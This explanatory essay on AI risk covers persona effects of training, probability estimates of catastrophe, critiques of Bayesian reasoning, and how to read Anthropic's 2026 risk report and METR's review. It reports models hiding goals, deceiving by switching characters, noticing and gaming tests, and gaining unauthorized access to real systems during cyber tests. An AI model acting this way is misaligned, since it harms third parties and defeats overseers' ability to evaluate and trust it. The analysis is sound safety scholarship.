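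Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a plan for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's text, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Before assistant training, the same model usually gave each side about 50% across many versions of the test. A pure predictor would have no reason to expect a coin to fall the way the Assistant prefers, so assistant training had changed more than the model's credences about the Assistant.

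The experiments support the looser claim that pre-training links behaviors that tend to occur in the same characters, and that fine-tuning on one of them often brings out the others. Bayes' theorem can indicate which way a model will change, but not reliably how much.

### What would follow for safety

If even the looser claim is right, developers should judge a training example by the character it implies as well as by the answer it rewards. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant that must keep its instructions confidential. Training it to deny having any would reward lying and might make it less honest elsewhere, so they would train it to say that it can't reveal them.

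The stories in the pre-training text would also matter. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. They recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave well, and cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of harmful AI behavior in pre-training made the assistant more harmful, while more descriptions of good behavior made it better. Bengio's Scientist AI would be trained on records of who claimed what, so that it doesn't imitate characters.

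Familiar characters might also be easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their tests showed no misaligned answers at that level. Developers could use such features as an early warning, at least for kinds of bad character they know how to look for.

The Bayesian reading is less reassuring about scheming, because a schemer is as likely as an honest assistant to give good answers in training. The same problem arises with a character that behaves well only in conversation, though training on a wider range of situations would help rule that character out. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after standard alignment training, their models behaved safely in chat but remained misaligned when carrying out tasks.

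Inoculation has a similar weakness. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the misaligned behavior, which a developer who tested only the default settings would miss.

An honest character would not be enough to prevent deception if other parts of the model also pursue goals. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice on every other subject and switch to Bob for that one. Users would be deceived even though neither character was lying, and examining either character's honesty would not reveal the problem. Marks and colleagues expect that much more assistant training will create more opportunities for goals to develop outside any character, though they saw no clear sign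 of this during 2025.

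## Putting a number on AI catastrophe

A model that hides its goals might not cause a catastrophe, because people might catch it in time or it might lack the power to do serious harm. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster has to combine the chance of such a model with the chances of everything else that would have to go wrong. Some researchers multiply the probabilities of the premises in an argument for disaster, some multiply the chances that humanity's defenses fail, and some ask forecasters for their estimates. The results range from less than 1% to more than 60%.

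### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power over people. By an existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument is about systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what they could do with power. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

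| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
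| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Scheming matters mostly to the third premise, because it is one way a dangerous system could look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave this premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before deployment. He also gave the fifth premise 40%, because a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control.

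He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. The result ranged from about 1% with his lowest plausible inputs to about 40% with his highest, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that calculations like this tend to come out too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The essay *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* divides it into three mistakes. People don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

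In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win, at about 2%. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, and a 50% chance at each gives 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

The essay criticizes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He multiplied a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerous, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the systems could then defeat humanity. He knew of Yudkowsky's objection and replied that each figure was already conditional on the earlier defenses failing.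 He added that people also make the opposite mistake when they find a detailed story convincing and forget to multiply the probabilities of its steps.

The essay replies that people can tell themselves to assume the earlier failures without properly imagining them. It also lists routes to disaster that the five stages omit, such as people being gradually outcompeted. (The blogger had estimated deliberate misuse separately, at 8%.) But the essay's best example shows that stages can push an estimate up as easily as down. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. The implied chance of catastrophe over the century is 63%.

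Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by redoing his estimate with three premises instead of six. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. As he admits, this is a weak check because he was already used to the six-premise version. His better reply is that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also accepts the point about other routes, so he calls his figure a lower bound.

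### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. Their four answers are that science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, that people ban such AI, that powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, and that people reliably detect and disable any system that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. As in Carlsmith's argument, each probability assumes that the earlier stories have already failed:

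| Science stops | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The bottom row shows a pessimist who is 90% confident that each escape will fail. Compared with the top row, each escape is nine times less likely to succeed, and destruction is 6,561 times more likely. Because the probabilities are multiplied, disagreements that seem modest at each step lead to an enormous disagreement about the chance of destruction.

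Cappelen and his co-authors think the top row is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%, but they don't choose a row. Suppose there is an 80% chance that science stalls or a ban holds. Alignment and oversight together would then have to succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the total risk under 5%.

Each success is harder because they require humanity to survive for a few thousand years, and small risks accumulate. If oversight failed fatally in one year out of 1,000, on average, the chance of at least one such failure in 2,000 years would be 86%. Their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, as well as extinction. Their 66% and Carlsmith's 5% are therefore estimates of the probability of different outcomes, and much of the gap between them could remain even if everyone agreed about how AI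 works.

### Replies in *Philosophy of AI*

In one of several commentaries the journal published on the paper, Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, pointed out that the method overestimates the risk if it leaves out a way humanity could survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People would survive in this world even though no human oversees the systems and the systems' goals don't protect them.

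Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would make the list complete, but Dung argues that this wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. He proposes using both methods. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, since some stories may be missing, and an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, since it may omit routes to disaster. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

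In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are happy to add the fifth story, but they doubt that it changes much. Someone estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party can list illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter as reasons the friend might stay away, and it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

The effect of a missing story depends on its chance of success. A fifth story with a 10% chance would reduce the pessimist's 66% to 59%, while one with a 50% chance would halve it. The analogy to friends missing parties is not very reassuring, because we have no comparable experience of civilizations surviving superintelligence. Dung's bounds also account only for omitted stories, so the true risk could lie outside them if the probabilities of the listed stories are wrong.

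Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes one of those probabilities, the chance of alignment. He argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours, and could want power, without wanting enough of it to destroy us. He compares them to nation-states, which also have conflicting goals and seek power. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AI. They add that they never claimed alignment was almost certain to fail. If the pessimist raised the chance of alignment from 10% to 50% and left the other probabilities alone, the risk would fall from 66% to 36%.

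### When the steps depend on each other

Both methods give the right answer if every probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky worries that people say they are doing this but judge each step on its own, which could change the answer.

Suppose some hidden fact, such as how quickly AI improves, makes the world either dangerous or fairly safe, with equal probability. In the dangerous world, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises are each 30 percentage points more likely than he said, and in the safe world each is 30 points less likely. For the pessimist with four survival stories, each defense always fails in the dangerous world and fails 80% of the time in the safe one. Averaged across the two worlds, each step is as likely as before.

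| | Steps judged separately | Dangerous world | Safe world | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's premises | 5.1% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Four stories, each failing 90% of the time | 65.6% | 100% | 41.0% | 70.5% |

Judging the steps separately therefore makes both results too low. Carlsmith's result more than doubles when this is corrected, because the third premise, if true, is strong evidence for the dangerous world and raises its probability from 50% to 87.5%. The probability of the fourth premise should then be 87.5% instead of 65%, and that of the fifth 67% instead of 40%. The pessimist's result changes less because each failure was already likely.

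Dependence can also reduce the risk. Cappelen et al. suggest that a serious AI accident could persuade governments to ban dangerous research. A failure of oversight would then make a ban more likely, and multiplying separate estimates would overstate the risk. Nobody knows which kind of dependence is stronger. Carlsmith's revision from 5% to more than 10% is about as large as the change in the table, so wrongly assuming independence could affect an estimate as much as a year's worth of new evidence.

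### Asking forecasters

The third method is to ask people for their estimates, without requiring an explicit model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent five months estimating the chances of various disasters. Some were experts on those risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. They discussed their forecasts in stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

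The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organizers had hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to the same answer, but the groups still disagreed.

The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. After long discussions, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 points by only about one. Much of the dispute was about how soon things could go wrong, since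 the groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. Over that period, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures than the superforecasters did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The paper also quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% for a catastrophe, and a range of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. People often call such a figure a p(doom), but Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the definitions, conditions and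 time periods differ. It also flags estimates by people who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced AI.

### What a good record shows

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Here are the probabilities that each had given to what actually happened:

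| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favor. But they are far from independent, because one fast-improving technology produced them all, so the weight of evidence is probably closer to that of a single question. Across all the questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

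Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of later forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most had correctly expected little effect on output and employment so far.

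This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but it has a more limited effect on estimates of catastrophe. Treating Carlsmith's first premise as certain raises his 5.1% to 7.9%, and treating the second as certain too raises it to 9.9%. The other four premises are about how AI systems behave and how people respond, and scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence about those. Faster progress could also leave less time for safety research, which would raise the probabilities of the later premises, but that would need a separate argument.

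The institute tested this more directly by checking whether the more accurate forecasters in the tournament gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero. So the superforecasters' record on ordinary questions is not a good reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%, and the experts' better record on AI tests is not enough to settle the question in favor of 3%.

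If humanity survives to 2100, that will be almost no evidence about whether 0.38% or 3% was the better forecast of extinction. The lower forecast implies a 99.62% probability of survival and the higher one implies 97%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.03. It would take about 86 independent questions of this kind, all with the same outcome, to favor the lower forecast by ten to one.

Forecasts are becoming easier to produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how quickly this success fades on unusual questions, and human extinction is an extreme case.

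### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. There is also no well-tested theory from which to calculate the probability, as there can be for physical hazards. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their skill at judging events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government has to justify restrictions to citizens who reasonably disagree, and that a number based on personal judgment can't provide that justification.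 They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and are useful even if the risk is negligible.

The usual answer is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%, so a government that rejects it as too costly is acting as if the risk were lower.

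This answer is right that ignoring the risk is also a bet. It doesn't show that 3% is reliable, or that officials could defend it to someone who believes 0.38%. But officials often don't need an exact figure, because they can start from the decision and work out how high the risk would have to be:

| Cost of the rule | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Median expert (3%) | Median superforecaster (0.38%) |
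|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1% | Yes | No |
| 50 | 50% | No | No |

Only the decision about the middle rule depends on which estimate is right. The cheap rule passes the test that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, at least for these two estimates, and would pass it fully if it also had benefits unrelated to catastrophe. The thresholds depend on the assumed cost of a catastrophe, which people who give great weight to future generations would put far above 1,000. With a cost of a million, even the most expensive rule would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.05%, so the dispute over values can matter more than the one over probabilities.

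### When to calculate

A single figure can mislead policymakers even if it is accurate, because it includes a guess about what they will do. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% assumes a 60% chance that people would shut dangerous systems down after a near miss. If governments lost that chance because they took the low figure as a reason not to prepare for a shutdown, the risk would be 6.5% by his own numbers. For this reason, Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that decision-makers may need the probability of disaster under each possible policy instead of one overall probability. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks on which AI forecasters have yet to prove themselves.

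Numbers also help most when people already know roughly what could happen. A doctor who has narrowed an illness down to four diseases should weigh their probabilities before choosing a treatment, but if the illness is unlike any she has seen, she would do better to run more tests than to argue over whether the first disease on her list has a probability of 40% or 45%. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is closer to diagnosing the unfamiliar illness, as the effect of a fifth survival story shows, so finding a missing scenario may be more useful than refining the figures for the known ones.

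Some decisions can't wait until the list is complete, so it still makes sense to use numbers before then. Carlsmith gave his numbers mainly so that people who disagreed with him could find out where. Someone who disagrees only about the third premise, and thinks the overall risk is 0.5%, must put that premise at about 4% instead of his 40%. The two can then argue about how hard it is to build safe systems.

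## Critics of credences, and one safety review read in two ways

Some critics of estimates like Carlsmith's object to the method as well as the particular numbers. They think good reasoning about hard questions doesn't consist of holding credences in a list of claims. Their objections apply to test results as well as forecasts, and can change what a reader concludes from a safety review.

### The perfect reasoner as a lookup table

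*Against strong bayesianism* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes an imaginary machine called Blockhead, a gigantic table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive within a million years. Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence for all that time, but nobody would study it to learn how advanced AI thinks, because it only looks up answers. Ngo thinks Solomonoff's predictor misleads people in the same way, because it finds the right answer by simulating every possible universe rather than by thinking.

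He also imagines a literal-minded student, Alice, who tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. The ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from its old evidence, so Alice decides never to reconsider hers. It considers every hypothesis, so she starts worrying about evil demons. It gains nothing from predicting results in advance, so she stops making predictions. Her Bayesian friend Bob objects each time, appealing to common sense about limited time or human bias. The remaining advice is to update often, start from base rates and treat beliefs as matters of degree. Ngo agrees with this advice but thinks it can be justified without appealing to an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power.

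The standard defense is that the Bayesian ideal explains why the advice works. Ngo quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that Bayesian probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation people use. A commenter compares the ideal to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. A good engine designer should know its equations, even though the equations alone can't improve a car.

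Another commenter gives a practical example. A large company's spelling and grammar checker combined a prior with evidence, but so many people had altered the code that nobody there knew this. He worked out what the code did and noticed that it raised two of the terms to different powers, which made no sense to him as probability theory. The powers had seemed to work only because some of the test data had leaked into the training data, and fixing this improved the checker.

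The example supports Yudkowsky, but a spelling checker chooses among corrections that somebody can list. The theory helps much less when the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis.

### Claims that are only partly true

In 2024 Ngo raised the more basic objection that Bayesians assign credences to statements that must be either true or false. If he says a grocery store is 500 meters from his house, that is probably true as an approximation but false as an exact distance. Similarly, "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but not exactly, because every point on a sphere is equally far from its center and the Earth has mountains.

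Scientific theories have the same problem. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be completely true, and Newton's mechanics is further from the truth. Someone who could only assign credences to the theories being exactly true would have to put both near zero, which would hide how much better relativity is. Ngo would instead assign degrees of truth to whole models of the world.

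Ngo also thinks that Bayesians misdescribe how science advances. They measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. A hundred bits would pick out one theory from a list of 2^100, so if every physicist with a doctorate in the field had contributed one usable bit about how to unite relativity with quantum mechanics, he writes, they would have solved the problem many times over. The physicists are stuck because they have no such list, and most of their work goes into building theories that could be on it. Ngo treats Bayesian reasoning as a special case that applies once people have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. Since nobody has a detailed model of superintelligence, he thinks nobody should be very confident about it.

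One critic replied that the inaccuracy in the grocery store example should be measured in meters, not degrees of truth. A Bayesian can be 95% confident that the store is between 450 and 550 meters away. If a word has several meanings, the listener can assign credences to what the speaker meant. In the version of Bayesianism associated with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, every probability belongs to some larger model of the world, so credences apply to models as well as to isolated sentences.

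This reply works well for distances and ambiguous words. It can also handle Newton's mechanics, through claims such as "this theory predicts the orbits of most planets to within one part in a million". But someone has to decide which errors matter, and probability theory doesn't determine which ones do. The critic accepts that Bayesianism offers little guidance on how to solve such problems and argues only that it doesn't make them harder to solve.

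"This AI model is misaligned" is also a vague claim. A model might follow its instructions in four runs out of five and break them in the fifth. Asking for the probability that it is misaligned encourages people to give a number before they have agreed on what counts as misaligned.

### What could replace credences

Ngo later found a partial replacement in logical induction, where traders bet on mathematical claims. He compares these traders to scientific theories. A trader or theory doesn't have to predict everything, several can be partly right at once, and most are not yet under consideration. A trader's wealth would then roughly measure how true its model is.

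He points out several difficulties with this. If a mostly true theory divided its money among 100 slightly different versions of itself, each version would be about as true as the original but have only 1% of the money. A trader can also get rich without any view of the world, for example by buying "A or B" whenever it costs less than A alone. A commenter adds that the published algorithm divides the budget among traders more or less arbitrarily, so the amounts may mean little.

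Ngo also discusses whether a theory should get credit for fitting evidence that people already had. Solomonoff's predictor gives full credit, which is safe because a theory with the answers written into it needs more bits and so has a lower prior. Scientists can't count the bits in their theories, so they trust successful predictions more than explanations after the fact. Logical induction goes further and rewards traders only for new evidence. Another commenter suggests keeping Solomonoff's Bayesian ideal but assuming that people's measurements of complexity are very noisy, which would explain why scientists prefer advance predictions.

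In *Agents as webs of beliefs*, Ngo keeps credences but requires each belief to be consistent only with nearby ones, instead of requiring them all to fit one probability distribution. He also treats actions and goals as kinds of belief. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and 4% if she doesn't, and gives herself a 25% chance of training. Her credence in winning is then 12%. If her wish to win raises that credence to 28%, she can make her beliefs consistent again by raising her credence that she will train to 75%. Believing that she will train makes her more likely to do it, so her wish has changed what she does.

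In the same example, a runner who wants to win should make sure she trains, but pushing the credence above 36% would force her to believe something false about the race. Ngo's remedy is to let wishes influence beliefs weakly and evidence influence them strongly, so that wishes mostly change beliefs that can be self-fulfilling. He calls the model informal and leaves open what it means for a claim made in high-level concepts to be true. Nobody could yet use it to prove a safety bound like those for Bayesian guardrails.

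### Conjecture and criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose theories and try hard to refute them. Vaden Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* applies this idea to decisions. Masrani, who researches Bayesian methods in machine learning, objects to Bayesianism as a theory of knowledge, not as a set of statistical tools.

To maximize expected utility, people must first choose a list of options, probabilities and utilities. If they made those choices by maximizing expected utility, they would need another list, and so on without end. Masrani accepts that evolution might have supplied a starting point, but then people must be using some other method as well. He suggests that they invent options, criticize them, and repeat the process for as long as the decision's importance justifies. When a friend couldn't decide whether to quit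 his job, Masrani suggested part-time work or a leave of absence, which the friend would have missed by only comparing the expected utilities of quitting and staying.

Masrani takes the risk from AI seriously because he thinks the case for ignoring it did not survive criticism, but he rejects any probability that isn't constrained by data or simulations. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, starts from a roughly 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%, and says nobody would learn anything from the exchange.

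That is too dismissive of numbers that people can later check. AI progress since Ord wrote has made 0.00001% look like a much worse estimate than one in two. The objection is stronger for estimates of human extinction, because forecasters can't build up a track record on them. If two options survive criticism, Masrani advises continuing to criticize them until only one does, which doesn't help someone who has to decide today.

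*EAs Should Use Less Bayesian Reasoning*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, makes the related objection that updating can't make up for an arbitrary starting point. It argues that someone who starts at 10% when the right figure is one in ten million would need an overwhelming amount of evidence to reach it. The odds would have to change by a factor of about 1.1 million, which takes about six independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 each. That is achievable where evidence is plentiful, but it may not be for a question such as AI takeover. Commenters replied that someone who knows very little should start with a wide spread of values, or use a range of probabilities. The essay's author later said it would have been better to present the objections as reasons for less confidence in Bayesian estimates than as an attack on Bayesianism.

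### Anthropic's claim and METR's review

A dispute about the safety of real models shows the difference these views make. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models up to July 15. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

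Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and that nobody has noticed. If they did have it, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe, so the rating depends heavily on the claim that they don't. Four grounds support that claim:

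- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes that were adversarial by design
- the particular training these models received
- an assessment of their alignment.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

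The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and could also use its own measurements of the model and some early results from unreleased tests.

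*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* calls reasoning from limited capabilities an inability argument. A model that can't carry out the steps of a catastrophe can't cause one, so the argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that does AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

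### The review in likelihood ratios

A Bayesian reader would ask how much more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is scheming. Neither Anthropic nor METR published such figures, so the following ones are only illustrative. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 10%, and the model passes a test that 95% of safe models and 90% of schemers pass. The posterior is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

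The reader has learned almost nothing from the test. If only 20% of schemers would pass, the same result would reduce the credence to 2.3%. Reducing it from 10% to below 1% would take two independent passes of the stronger test or 45 of the weaker one.

METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods concerns the pass rate among schemers. A reader who thinks that rate is equally likely to be 20% or 90% should use the average, 55%, which gives a 6.0% posterior probability of scheming.

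It matters whether the four grounds in Anthropic's report are independent. Suppose each is three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If they are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 729, for a credence of about 0.14%. But if a schemer that could get past one of them would get past them all, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the credence is 3.6%. Readers can't tell which figure is closer just by counting the grounds.

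The Bayesian reader can still agree that the overall risk is low. If a scheming model has only a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 9.5% credence in scheming implies a risk of about one in 10,000. If the next model has a 10% chance of being able to cause one, the risk rises to almost 1%, even though the evidence about scheming is the same. This fits METR's view that the models were probably safe for now, mostly because their abilities were limited.

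### When a model notices the test

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* cites. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that models' awareness of being tested may be more widespread than it believes. LawZero found that models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, which suggests that models might notice more invasive tests too.

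Suppose that a schemer passes the stronger test 20% of the time if it doesn't notice the test. If it does notice, it behaves like a safe model and passes 95% of the time. With the same 10% prior, a pass then has these effects:

| Schemers that notice the test | Schemers that pass | Credence in scheming after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| 93% | 90% | 9.5% |
| All | 95% | 10% |

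Awareness alone can therefore make the strong test no better than the weak one. More tests of the same kind don't solve this. If half of all schemers always notice the test, passing any number of tests can rule out only the other half, and the credence never falls below 5.3%.

A model that thinks it is in a test might also behave worse than it otherwise would, for example by attacking a system because it thinks the system isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Failing such a test can therefore be weak evidence of scheming too. If 80% of schemers fail and 5% of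 safe models do, a failure raises the credence in scheming from 10% to 64%. If 40% of safe models fail because they think the systems aren't real, the credence rises only to 18%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the institute found the model had gone beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

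This result is hard to interpret if "safe" and "scheming" are the only hypotheses. A schemer that suspected a test would have had a reason to stay within the limits. If a reckless model oversteps in 20% of runs and a careful schemer in 5%, each run with a violation favors recklessness over scheming by four to one. A reader who hadn't considered recklessness might wrongly count the same runs as evidence of scheming. Ngo's complaint is justified here, because thinking of the third hypothesis matters more than calculating the odds between the first two.

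### The review as a question of severity

A reader influenced by Popper would ask what could have shown Anthropic's claim to be false. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. In the example, a schemer has a 10% chance of failing the first test and an 80% chance of failing the second, so this reader also prefers the second. This standard is compatible with Bayesian statistics. Gelman and Shalizi, who wrote about what happens when a Bayesian's hypotheses are all false, argue for testing statistical models in much this way.

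The two readers disagree about the role of the prior. If a Bayesian starts with a 0.1% credence in scheming and the model passes the weak test, the credence falls to 0.095%. The Bayesian can call scheming very unlikely, although the test added almost nothing. The severity reader would reply that nobody has properly tested the claim, whatever the starting credence. For this reader, METR's most important finding is that Anthropic's methods might not have detected a higher risk. The Bayesian treats that finding as one input, which low capabilities can outweigh.

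They would also disagree about Anthropic's experience with earlier models. A Bayesian can use it to set a lower prior for the new ones. The severity reader gives it little weight, because checking the old models could not have revealed problems in the new ones.

A severity reader would also object to the wording of the claims. "Very unlikely" and "low" don't rule out any particular observation. Even nine violations in 43 runs don't refute the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It would be easier to test a prediction that outside investigators will find no unsanctioned action in 1,000 ordinary tasks. If each task independently had a one in 100 chance of a violation, and the investigators could recognize every violation, the prediction would fail more than 99.9% of the time.

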